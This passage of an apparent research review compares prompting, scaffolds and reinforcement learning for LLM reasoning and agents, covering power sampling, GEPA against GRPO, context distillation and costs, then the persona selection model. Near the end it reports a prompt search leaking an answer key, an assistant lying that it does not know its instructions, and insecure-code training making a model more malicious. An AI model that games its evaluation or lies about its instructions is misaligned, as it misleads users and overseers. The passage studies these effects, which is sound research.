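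Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on MATH500 and beat it on programming, which the GRPO models hadn't been trained on. It also kept its advantage over repeated attempts, while GRPO's gains levelled off. But lowering the temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained from power sampling on MATH500.

The programming scores are less reliable. In *Power-SMC* (2026), Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B scores 64.0% on HumanEval with ordinary sampling, almost twice Karan and Du's figure, and 76.2% with power sampling. That is a gain of 12 points, compared with 29 in Karan and Du's results. Differences in the prompt or in how the evaluation program extracts the code could explain the discrepancy.

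Power sampling needs no training but uses much more computation per answer. For answers of about 680 tokens, Karan and Du estimate that it generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This multiplier grows in proportion to answer length, so with the same settings it would be about 85 for an answer of 6,500 tokens. The method is also awkward for agents, because rewriting an early part of a run would mean undoing every tool call after it.

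Later methods are faster. Azizi and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many answers in parallel. On MATH500, their method took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 28 times for Karan and Du's method on the same hardware, and was about equally accurate. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, choose one token at a time instead. They prove that the exact next-token probability is

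$$\pi_\alpha(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t})^\alpha\, \zeta(x_t), \qquad \zeta(x_t) = \sum_{x_{>t}} p(x_{>t} \mid x_{<t}, x_t)^\alpha$$

where $x_{>t}$ is a possible continuation after the token $x_t$. The first factor is what low temperature uses, and $\zeta$ measures how concentrated the model's probability is on a few continuations. In the example with tokens A and B, $\zeta$ is 1 for A and 1/3 for B, which turns 0.36 into 0.12. Ji and colleagues estimate $\zeta$ by sampling continuations for the most promising tokens, and report that this cuts the delay by a factor of more than ten.

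### A few tokens that the base model would not choose

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling on harder problems. They trained their main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with GRPO on mathematics, without supervised fine-tuning first. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 10.00% to 19.32%.

Power sampling recovered no more of this gain than greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. On the 2024 problems, it scored 9.58%, compared with 16.67% for greedy decoding and 23.13% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. On the 2025 problems, the scores in the same order were 13.75%, 13.33% and 22.92%. Power sampling also produced more responses that ended in repetition or never reached a final answer. On MATH-500, it improved accuracy but recovered only 18% of the gain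 from reinforcement learning.

The same calculation on Karan and Du's results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives 87%. Part of the difference comes from the baseline. Karan and Du measured improvement over sampling at temperature 1, while Zhang and colleagues used 0.6, which already sharpens the distribution. Karan and Du's figure falls to 61% when measured from low-temperature sampling, so the baseline doesn't explain the whole difference. On AIME, most of the base model's answers are wrong, and its confidence may be a poor guide to which ones are right.

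Zhang and colleagues then looked for the parts of an answer that produce the gain. They ran the base model and the RL model side by side on the same text. When the two models' most probable next tokens differed, they took the RL model's token. Everywhere else, they sampled from the base model. The RL model supplied about 4% of the tokens.

| Method on the 120 AIME problems | Accuracy (%) | Solved in 16 attempts (%) |
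|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00 | 30.00 |
| Base model, opening with "Alright" | 13.23 | 35.00 |
| The same, with the base model's top token wherever the two models differ | 14.74 | 36.67 |
| Base model with the RL model's tokens wherever they differ | 18.44 | 43.33 |
| RL model | 19.32 | 40.00 |
| Base model, with "Wait" forced by a fixed rule | 4.48 | 20.83 |

Replacing 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Each replacement also affects what the base model writes next, and answers grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, nearly as long as the RL model's. At that length, 4% is about 250 tokens.

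The opening word of an answer accounts for about a third of the gain. The RL model starts its answers with "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model often starts calculating right away. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy by 3.2 points. This fits the inferred-author account, since "Alright" suggests someone about to think a problem through, and a prompt can supply the word without training.

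The rest of the RL model's behavior is harder to imitate. The RL model uses "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times, but forcing "Wait" at fixed points made the base model much worse. When the answer also opened with "Alright", adding the forced "Wait" reduced accuracy to 0.26%. In one successful answer, the RL model inserted "Wait" just after a total, and the base model then checked for double counting. A rule that inserts "Wait" at every similar-looking point also interrupts sound reasoning. About three quarters of the replacements in successful answers to the hardest problems were ordinary changes of wording.

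With more attempts, the RL model lost its advantage, as Yue and colleagues would predict. At 256 attempts, it solved 61.4% of the problems and the base model solved 61.6%. Token replacement solved 67.5%, a statistically significant lead over the RL model but not quite over the base model. Choosing between the two models at random for each complete answer, with the odds set to match the accuracy of token replacement, solved only 61.45%. The RL model's choices are therefore more useful than one would judge from its own results over many attempts, because token replacement keeps more of the base model's variety.

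These results come mainly from one small model, with answers capped at 8,192 tokens. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison between power sampling and token replacement on two other models, and the 256-attempt test on one of them. They tested "Alright" and "Wait" only on the main model. Token replacement runs both models at every step, so each attempt takes more compute. It also can't replace training, because it needs the RL model to choose the tokens.

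The base model could carry out most of the reasoning once the RL model had made certain choices, but power sampling, a forced opening and fixed rules all failed to produce those choices. Bringing out an ability can therefore require information that the developers have so far obtained only through training.

### Repeated attempts at tool use

Mathematics may be a special case because pretraining data contain so many worked solutions. Oh and colleagues ran the same comparison on agents that call tools over several turns. They tested 14 pairs of openly available models, each pair consisting of a base model and its post-trained version, and gave every model up to 128 attempts at each task. The tasks came from BFCL and ACEBench, which test tool calls, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

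Oh and colleagues gave the base models a scaffold made up of a simple system prompt and a more forgiving parser for tool calls. Across eight base models, this raised the share of BFCL tasks solved in one attempt from 5.6% to 15.6%, and the share solved within 32 attempts from 15.2% to 49.1%. The scaffold made little difference on ACEBench, where the base models already did well.

With this scaffold, the base models again had much lower accuracy but eventually overtook the post-trained versions in most cases. Gemma-4-31B on WebShop is a clear example:

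| Outcome over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes succeeds | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never succeeds | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training made the model solve a quarter of the tasks on every attempt, but it also increased the share of tasks that the model never solved. The base model overtook the post-trained one after about three attempts per task. The smallest Gemma-4 base model had still not overtaken its post-trained version after 128 attempts.

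Oh and colleagues summarise such changes in a measure they call the sharpening tax. For each model, they calculate how much it gains from retries, relative to how often its first attempt fails:

$$S(K) = \frac{\text{pass@}K - M}{1 - \text{pass@}1}$$

where $M$ is the average of the pass rates for every number of attempts from 1 to $K-1$.

The tax is the base model's $S(K)$ minus the post-trained model's. At 128 attempts, it was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

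The tax can be positive even when the post-trained model solves more tasks than the base model at every number of attempts. Suppose a base model solves 20%, 35% and 45% of tasks with one, two and three attempts, and the post-trained version solves 50%, 55% and 57%. With $K = 3$, $S$ is 0.22 for the base model and 0.09 for the post-trained version, so the tax is 0.13. The post-trained version gains less from retries partly because it solves more tasks on the first attempt.

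The comparison also favours the base models in some ways. They used the special scaffold, while the post-trained models used each benchmark's default scaffold because they performed worse with the special one. In the main tests, Oh and colleagues also switched off the post-trained models' thinking mode, which lets them write out long reasoning before acting. Since the post-trained models had usually gone through several kinds of training, the results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

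Oh and colleagues did isolate it in a smaller experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already follows instructions, on two grid puzzles. The percentages are averages over five runs.

| Puzzle | Method | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Before reinforcement learning | 20.7 | 76.6 |
| | PPO | 46.5 | 55.0 |
| | PPO with adjusted temperature | 61.1 | 69.7 |
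| FrozenLake | Before reinforcement learning | 26.3 | 89.1 |
| | PPO | 63.7 | 74.1 |
| | PPO with adjusted temperature | 65.0 | 80.0 |

PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The adjusted temperature makes sampling during training more random on puzzles the model keeps failing and less random on those it has mastered. This improved both measures, so part of the loss comes from how the model explores during training. But neither version solved as many puzzles in 128 attempts as the original model.

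### How far do these results carry over to agents?

The pattern from mathematics seems to carry over to short tool-use tasks that a program can reset and check. Fewer agent tasks outside benchmarks can be reset and checked this way. An agent that books a flight or writes to a customer usually gets one attempt, so a base model that succeeds once in fifty tries is of little use. Oh and colleagues found that the chance of a base model succeeding on every one of many attempts fell to almost zero.

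Small gains in reliability matter far more in a long task than in a short answer. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must go right, and a base model gets each step right 90% of the time. It would need about 38,000 attempts on average to complete the task once. If training raises its success rate per step to 99%, it will complete the task in 37% of attempts. Every step was already easy for the base model, yet no practical amount of sampling would match the trained agent unless a program could check and repeat individual steps. This example overstates the effect, because agents can often recover from mistakes.

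Oh and colleagues expected tool use to be rare in pretraining data. Qin and colleagues suggest that developers now include agent material in that data. If so, the base models may succeed partly because they have already been trained on similar material.

The largest gap in the evidence is scale. These experiments used models of at most 35 billion parameters, and the controlled experiments trained them for hundreds or a few thousand steps. Lambert has argued that a model's potential comes mostly from pretraining and that later training brings it out. Oh and colleagues note his caveat that this may fit lighter training better than the compute-heavy reinforcement learning that leading developers use. Outside researchers can't run the same comparison on the strongest agents because they don't have access to those developers' base models.

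## On agent tasks, when does prompting match training?

In published tests, prompting matches or beats reinforcement learning when the model already follows instructions, the task takes only a few steps, and each failure comes with an explanation. Training does much better when starting from a base model, and probably also on mathematics and long command-line tasks. Few experiments compare the two directly, and the result often depends on how well the researchers implemented the losing method.

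### How GEPA searches for a prompt

The best-known direct comparison comes from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a program that improves an agent's prompts by trial and error and leaves the weights alone. The agent can consist of several modules, each of which is a call to a language model with its own prompt. The search works as follows:

1. The program divides the training tasks into a feedback set and a selection set, and scores the original agent on the selection set.
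2. It picks one version of the agent, runs it on three feedback tasks, and records the reasoning, tool calls and results.
3. An evaluator gives each run a score and, where possible, a written explanation, such as a compiler error or a list of documents the agent failed to find.
4. A language model reads one module's prompt together with these records and writes a new prompt for that module.
5. The program runs the new version on the same three tasks, and drops it if the score has not improved.
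6. If the score has improved, the program tests the new version on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool.
7. The program repeats steps 2 to 6 until it has used up its allowance of runs, then returns the version with the best average on the selection set.

In step 2, the program considers versions that have the best score on at least one selection task, removes those that another version equals or beats on every task, and favours versions that lead on more tasks. Suppose version X solves tasks 1 and 2, and version Y solves only task 3. A search that always refined the version with the highest average would never build on Y, whereas GEPA picks X two thirds of the time and Y one third. On four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always refining the version with the highest average.

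In a system that answers questions from several Wikipedia articles, one of the modules writes the second search query. Its original prompt was a single line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version explains that the first search often covers only one of the things the question is about, and that the second should look for what is missing. In its example, the first search found the population of a small parish but the question concerns the whole region, so the agent should search for the region. The model could have followed this advice from the start, but the original prompt didn't explain the purpose of the second search.

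### GEPA against GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, on six tasks. The February 2026 revision of their paper gives these scores for Qwen3-8B, which its developers had already post-trained. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each task.

| Task | What the agent does | Unchanged | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answers questions from several articles | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
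| HoVer | Finds the articles needed to check a claim | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| IFBench | Obeys exact instructions about an answer's form | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| PUPA | Consults an outside model without revealing private data | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | Solves contest mathematics problems | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | Solves varied mathematics problems | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
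| Average | | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored about six points higher on average with about a sixth of the rollouts. The paper's headline figure of 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GEPA used most of its rollouts to choose between prompts, and needed only 79 to 737 on the feedback tasks to reach its best results.

However, the two methods received different information. On HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA's evaluator named the documents that the agent still had to find, while GRPO learned only from scores. The name of a missing document can suggest a rule that applies to hundreds of questions, but a low score does not show why the agent failed. GEPA also had its largest leads on these two tasks, of 19 and 14 points. The experiment therefore shows the value of written feedback as much as the value of changing prompts instead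 of weights.

On AIME, a prompt can give general advice about checking work, but there is no pipeline for it to explain. GRPO scored 38% and prompting 32%. The test has 30 problems with five attempts at each, so the gap is nine correct answers out of 150.

GRPO did surprisingly poorly on other tasks. After 24,000 rollouts, it had gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, which suggests the training hardly worked on those two. One possible cause is that the main runs used low-rank updates, which train only small added matrices. But when Agrawal and colleagues trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer, with two searches instead of three, GEPA kept a similar lead. That makes the low-rank updates a less likely cause, at least on HoVer. The researchers also tried several learning rates by hand, but a better reinforcement learning recipe might still improve GRPO's results.

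The setting suits prompting in other ways. The original prompts were very short, so there was a lot of useful information to add, and Qwen3-8B could already follow the instructions it received. The two mathematics tasks each use a single model call and the others use a handful, far fewer steps than a coding agent that works through fifty commands.

Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3-8B also raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial OpenAI model, from 53.0 to 62.0. Prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it to 65.2. Trained weights can't be moved between unrelated models.

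Later researchers have made the search faster. *ROMA* (2026) describes GEPA+, a variant that needed 150 evaluations instead of GEPA's 560. It raised accuracy from 30.0% to 32.3% on AIME-2025 and from 85.6% to 91.7% on PAPILLON, a privacy test.

### Prompt search on longer tasks

*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026), which proposes a training method, argues that prompting works well on short tasks but often fails on long ones that require an agent to recover from mistakes. The paper presents this claim as background, not as its own finding. Direct evidence is limited and somewhat mixed.

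*Beyond Weight Updates* (Chen, 2026) comes closest to a full comparison. It tests one coding agent in four versions: unchanged, with weights trained by reinforcement learning, with a scaffold improved by GEPA, and with both. Here GEPA could change tool descriptions, worked examples and a library of written procedures as well as the prompt. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified (200 programming tasks) | OfficeBench (150 office tasks) | Terminal-Bench (100 command-line tasks) |
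|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 31 | 28 | 35 |
| Trained weights | 52 | 49 | 55 |
| Improved scaffold | 48 | 51 | 46 |
| Both | 61 | 63 | 64 |

On SWE-bench Verified, improving the scaffold achieved 81% of the gain from training, compared with 110% on OfficeBench and 55% on Terminal-Bench. The two methods differed by only eight, three and nine tasks, respectively. Combining them made a larger difference.

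The pattern in these results is plausible, but someone else needs to reproduce it. Chen is a single independent researcher, and his main results have no error bars. His median token counts per task are 1.5 million with trained weights, 0.8 million with the improved scaffold, and 2.3 million with both. The last number is exactly the sum of the other two, which would be an odd coincidence for medians. It also exceeds 1.6 million, the apparent maximum under his limits of 50 turns and 32,000 tokens of context.

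*Vestrum* (2026) tests GEPA on agents with much longer runs. On the AMA-Bench benchmark, GEPA improved an existing agent by a net 37 questions over three rounds of judging. On UltraHorizon, where an agent has to discover hidden rules, GEPA stopped after four iterations without finding a better prompt. *Vestrum* introduces a rival method that also learns how the scaffold should present the record of a run to the model. That method beat GEPA in every paired comparison, and its search on AMA-Bench used 9.5 million tokens, compared with GEPA's 15.7 million. *Vestrum* is evaluating its own method here, but it gives a reasonable explanation for part of the gap. Some questions depended on information that the scaffold hadn't shown the model in a usable form, and rewriting a prompt couldn't change that.

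It is also hard to tell whether a new prompt is better. Suppose tasks are pass or fail, the old prompt succeeds 40% of the time, and a new one succeeds 50%. On three tasks, the new prompt scores higher only 44% of the time, while a prompt with the same success rate as the old one would score higher 34% of the time. GEPA's check on three tasks so lets through many useless revisions, and sorting them out takes many more runs. This is practical when a run takes seconds but not when it takes half an hour. *p1* (2026) likewise finds that the success of prompt optimisation depends on how the reward varies, and gets better results by choosing informative training examples.

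Prompt search can also memorise its training tasks. GEPA instructs the rewriting model to include niche facts about the task, because the agent might not have access to them later. This helps when the facts apply to the whole task, such as how a search tool works. But *Vestrum* had to discard one GEPA run because a prompt contained the answer key.

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) found something similar on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with GPT-5.5 rewriting the prompts. The agent's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first set of tasks and 195 after the second. The additions were mostly lessons labelled with the names of individual tasks. A second variant, which could edit the scaffold's code, produced no working version in the first phase.

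Editing code has worked elsewhere. In an experiment in *Beneath the Surface* (2026), GEPA could revise all of a small coding agent, and the best version included changes to how the program ran shell commands. Such methods search over scaffolds, so "prompt optimisation" is no longer a very accurate name for them.

### One model under two scaffolds

The largest effect of changing the scaffold without changing the weights appears on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the same model under two scaffolds. The Standard harness is the same for all developers' models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI that keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and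 condense the conversation when it gets too long.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (thousands of dollars) | Provider Adapter cost (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

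The two scaffolds' best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The gap between them is 36 points at maximum effort and more than 80 at low effort. With its reasoning preserved, Astra did almost equally well at every setting. It didn't have to work out the game again before each move, and on the games solved under both scaffolds it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

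OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official scaffold at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

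But these results don't show that a scaffold can replace training, because the gap measures how well the scaffold fits a model that has already been trained. OpenAI says it trains its models with their reasoning retained and long conversations summarised, so the Standard harness removes something they were trained to rely on. A base model hasn't been trained this way, so retaining its reasoning might help it much less.

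The scaffold's effect varies between models. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents ten hours on one GPU to train small base models, then scored the trained models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7 with OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7 with OpenCode, an open-source one. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 17.1 with Anthropic's scaffold and 17.3 with OpenCode. The OpenCode figures come from single runs, but the OpenAI model's gap is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

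### One test before and after training

PostTrainBench also shows what training adds to a base model. Rank and colleagues used four base models from three developers, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters each. The table gives the models' average scores with a standard prompt, with worked examples, after Claude Opus 4.6 trained them for one test at a time, and after full post-training by their developers.

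| Test | Standard prompt | Worked examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Developers' post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
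| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Worked examples more than doubled the average score, but the developers' versions scored almost three times as high as that. The standard prompt used a chat format that base models handle badly, and the version with worked examples left it out. Removing the chat format probably explains much of the improvement on GSM8K, because the standard prompt for that test already contained ten examples.

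Function calling matters most for agents, and here prompting achieved almost nothing. The test requires a correctly written tool call with exact argument values, so a nearly correct call scores zero. Oh and colleagues' scaffold helped more on a different selection of BFCL tasks, but base models still failed most of those on the first attempt. Ten hours of training on one GPU raised the score on the first test to 75.9%, at a GPU cost of at most about $30 per model.

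On the other tests combined, models given the same amount of training did no better than base models with a few examples in the prompt. By the benchmark's own weights, function calling contributes about 5.5 points to Opus 4.6's lead over worked examples, which is more than the whole lead of 5.1. Brief training can teach a model an exact format, but broader ability seems to require the much longer post-training that developers do.

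Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi (2025), in *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar gain in models that already followed instructions. They trained small models on 4,000 examples of tool calls, using 500 steps of GRPO on a modest GPU, and gave zero reward for any output with text outside the call. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B rose from 6.1% to 71.1%, although its output was already valid JSON, the required format, before training. In one example, a smaller untrained model got a tool's name slightly wrong and left out an argument. A prompt with a few correct calls might have fixed some of these errors, but the experiment compares only untrained and trained models.

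On tasks with more steps, results depend heavily on the kind of training. *SRPO* (2026) compares standard methods on Qwen3-8B. WebShop is the simulated shop from the pass@k experiments, ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, and SWE-Lite consists of repairs to real programs. The figures are percentage success rates averaged over five runs.

| Method | WebShop | ALFWorld | SWE-Lite |
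|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.3 | 51.2 | 18.7 |
| Imitating expert runs | 56.8 | 68.4 | 24.3 |
| GRPO | 51.2 | 62.7 | 22.1 |
| PPO | 49.8 | 60.3 | 21.5 |
| Learning from a larger model | 61.8 | 72.4 | 28.6 |

Every method helped, but reinforcement learning on outcomes helped least. Expert runs show the model what to do at each step, while a reward at the end of a long run gives little indication of which steps mattered. (The paper presents a new method of its own, so its developers had no strong reason to get the most out of GRPO and PPO.)

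*T1* (2026) reports the opposite balance for an agent trained on command-line tasks. Imitation added 5.6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and reinforcement learning then added 14.6. The finished agent placed fourth in the paper's comparison, above Claude Opus 4.6. The two results may be compatible if imitation gets a model to succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

Experiments by Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, support that reading. They trained models to solve mathematics problems using a program that runs code. They first trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to imitate either ordinary reasoning edited to replace some parts with tool calls, or real runs that included failed calls and recoveries. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was 3.7% after training on the edited runs and 29.8% after training on the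 real ones. Reinforcement learning on varied problems then raised accuracy above 50% within 150 steps, while training on mathematics problems alone took 220 steps.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did not improve with the same algorithm and data because it rarely earned any reward. Yu and colleagues had it attempt each problem eight times, removed the problems it always or never solved, and adjusted the proportions of easy and hard ones. The model improved when trained on the new set. A weak result for reinforcement learning may therefore be due to the choice of training problems, and this may also be true of GRPO's small gains in the GEPA experiments.

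### Tuning the prompt and the weights together

A better prompt can make reinforcement learning faster. Suppose a model solves a task 1% of the time, and a prompt with useful advice raises this to 10%. The chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one success then rises from 8% to 57%, which gives the algorithm many more groups it can learn from.

*Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that evolves the system prompt while reinforcement learning updates the weights. The combination did significantly better than evolving prompts alone. The paper's explanation is that prompts can hold explicit knowledge, but skills that are hard to put into words often require weight updates. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) makes a similar division, treating prompts found by GEPA as "fast weights" and the model's parameters as "slow"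 ones. It keeps several complementary prompts rather than only the one that performs best on average.

Developers can also train the model that writes the prompts. *RLPE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an adviser model to read another model's traces and write one prompt that addresses that model's failures. The adviser isn't needed after it writes the prompt, and the model doing the task keeps its original weights. This would suit a developer who wants to improve a closed commercial model but can train a smaller open one.

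### Training a prompt's effect into the weights

Context distillation replaces a prompt with training by teaching a copy of the model to behave without the prompt as the original does with it. Askell and colleagues used this method for their assistant prompt. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) develops a version in which the copy, or student, learns from text it has written itself.

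For each task $x$, the student writes an answer $y$ without seeing the prompt $C$. At every token, the program compares the student's probabilities with those of the original model, the teacher, which has $C$ in its context. A typical loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid C, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_0$ the teacher. Suppose the prompt says to run the tests before submitting. With it, the model does so 90% of the time, and without it 30% of the time. Training raises the student's probability towards 90%. The target is the original model's distribution given the prompt, so here fine-tuning does aim at conditioning in the plain sense of fixing the opening tokens.

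Using the student's own text matters for agents because a student trained only to imitate the teacher's runs gets no examples of what the teacher would do after the student's mistakes. When the student generates the runs, it can also learn from the teacher's probabilities how to continue after those mistakes.

*Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) explains why ordinary fine-tuning on the outputs doesn't achieve the same result as distillation for image generators. A scaffold turns a user's short request into a detailed prompt that gives a better image. If the model is trained on detailed prompts paired with images, the scaffold's knowledge stays in the prompt, and the model still needs that prompt. Training on short requests paired with images discards the detailed prompt, which held the information about how to improve the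 image. In distillation, the teacher sees both the request and the detailed prompt, while the student sees only the request.

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* applies the method to system prompts for medical questions and detecting unsafe content, which another program has optimised. It also distils lessons a model has drawn from its earlier attempts. Putting a larger model's lessons in a smaller model's context made the smaller model worse, so distillation can sometimes use information that prompting can't.

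Distillation is limited because it trains the student to match the prompted model. It makes the gain from a good prompt permanent, but it doesn't reward the student for solving tasks that the prompted model fails.

### What each route costs

Prompt search is cheap when each run is cheap. Agrawal and colleagues spent $86 running GEPA with GPT-4.1 Mini on all six benchmarks. Scaffold search on long tasks can cost far more, because each candidate has to attempt many tasks. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) estimates that one search costs about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot, another programming benchmark.

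Chen puts his reinforcement learning run at about 800 H100 GPU-hours, which would cost $2,000 to $2,400 at the $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assume. He lists the scaffold search at zero GPU-hours, but his table counts only training, and both methods need computers to run the agent. So the search wasn't free, and reinforcement learning isn't always more expensive. Reinforcement learning does need more demanding infrastructure, though. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) points out that the usual methods take a lot of memory because they have to store rollouts, estimate a gradient for every token and often keep a second copy of the model for the KL penalty.

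A prompt also adds to the cost of every run. If an optimised prompt adds 2,000 tokens and the agent calls the model 50 times per task, each task uses 100,000 extra input tokens, which cost 2 cents at 20 cents per million. A training run that cost 2,000 dollars more than the prompt search and made the longer prompt unnecessary would pay for itself after 100,000 tasks. Many providers charge less for text that repeats from call to call, which raises the number of tasks needed to break even. Running a private copy of a model may also cost more than using a shared one, and the training must be repeated for each new version of the underlying model. A scaffold can even lower the running cost, as the Provider Adapter did on ARC-AGI-3.

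No experiment varies all of these conditions together, so the table is a judgement based on separate results. The row on task length has the weakest support.

| Condition | A better prompt or scaffold is likely to win | Training is likely to win |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Already post-trained and able to follow instructions | A base model, above all for exact tool calls |
| Number of rollouts | A few hundred to a few thousand | Tens of thousands, or a supply of good runs to imitate |
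| Feedback | Written explanations of what went wrong | Scores on many tasks that the model sometimes solves |
| Task length | Short pipelines, and long tasks where the agent is losing information it needs | Long tasks that depend on many small choices, such as command-line work |
| Running cost | Few tasks, or requirements that change often | Many similar tasks, where a long prompt would add to the cost of each |
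| Access to weights | None | Full access, or a developer's fine-tuning service |

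## How does behaviour from prompts and from training carry over to new situations?

Training a model on a narrow behaviour can change how it acts in situations that have little to do with the training data. The change is usually strongest when a new prompt resembles that data. The comparison with prompting is clearer for facts, where models often draw more inferences from text in their context than after fine-tuning on the same text.

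### What a reward leaves open

Suppose developers reward a model for writing text that people rate as positive. The model could come to write as if people are kind, or as if people hide what they think. Either would produce cheerful text and earn the reward, but they lead to different behaviour in new situations, because kind people help strangers and people who hide their feelings may trust each other very little.

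Treating the reward as evidence still leaves it unclear how rewarding positive text will change the model's behaviour in new situations. Suppose 5% of the model's text comes from kind communities, 15% from guarded ones and 80% from ordinary ones. Text from kind and guarded communities is positive 90% of the time, and text from ordinary ones 10% of the time. Conditioning on positive text raises the share from kind communities to 17% and the share from guarded ones to 52%. If people help a stranger 90% of the time in kind communities, 30% in guarded ones and 60% in ordinary ones, the share of the model's stories about strangers that show help falls from 57% to 50%. If kind communities had instead made up 15% of the text and guarded ones 5%, the same reward would have raised that share from 63% to 70%. Developers couldn't tell from the ratings which change had occurred, because the ratings would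 be the same in both cases.

Marks and colleagues give a more practical example, in which a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. The assistant could claim not to know what the instructions are, or it could say that it can't share them. Both answers would earn the same reward for confidentiality, but the first is a lie, and training on it may make the assistant more willing to lie about other things.

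### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed the persona selection model in February 2026 as a way to predict such effects. It extends the inferred-author account from prompts to training. On this account, a pretrained model can simulate many characters, or personas, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant's traits then largely determine how the finished system behaves. To predict the effect of a training example, we ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, because training on the example makes the Assistant more like that character.

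In its strictest form, this is Bayes' rule. For a kind of character $w$, a training prompt $x$ and an answer $y$,

$$p(w \mid x, y) \propto p(w)\; p(y \mid w, x)$$

Suppose the Assistant is a careful programmer with probability 90%, a careless one with probability 9% and a malicious one with probability 1%. When asked for ordinary code, these programmers write insecure code 2%, 30% and 80% of the time, respectively. One insecure answer raises the probability that the Assistant is malicious from 1% to 15%, and three independent ones raise it to 68%. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three would have been about equally likely to write it, so the probabilities would hardly have changed.

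Marks and colleagues think this strict form is somewhat too strong for the evidence. They claim only that one can predict much of what training does by thinking about characters. For example, they cite an experiment in which training a model to use archaic bird names also led it to state that the United States has 38 states. The two behaviours have no logical connection, but a nineteenth-century writer might show both.

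Training data can also give a model evidence about the Assistant without including examples of its behaviour. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, even though its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

### Emergent misalignment

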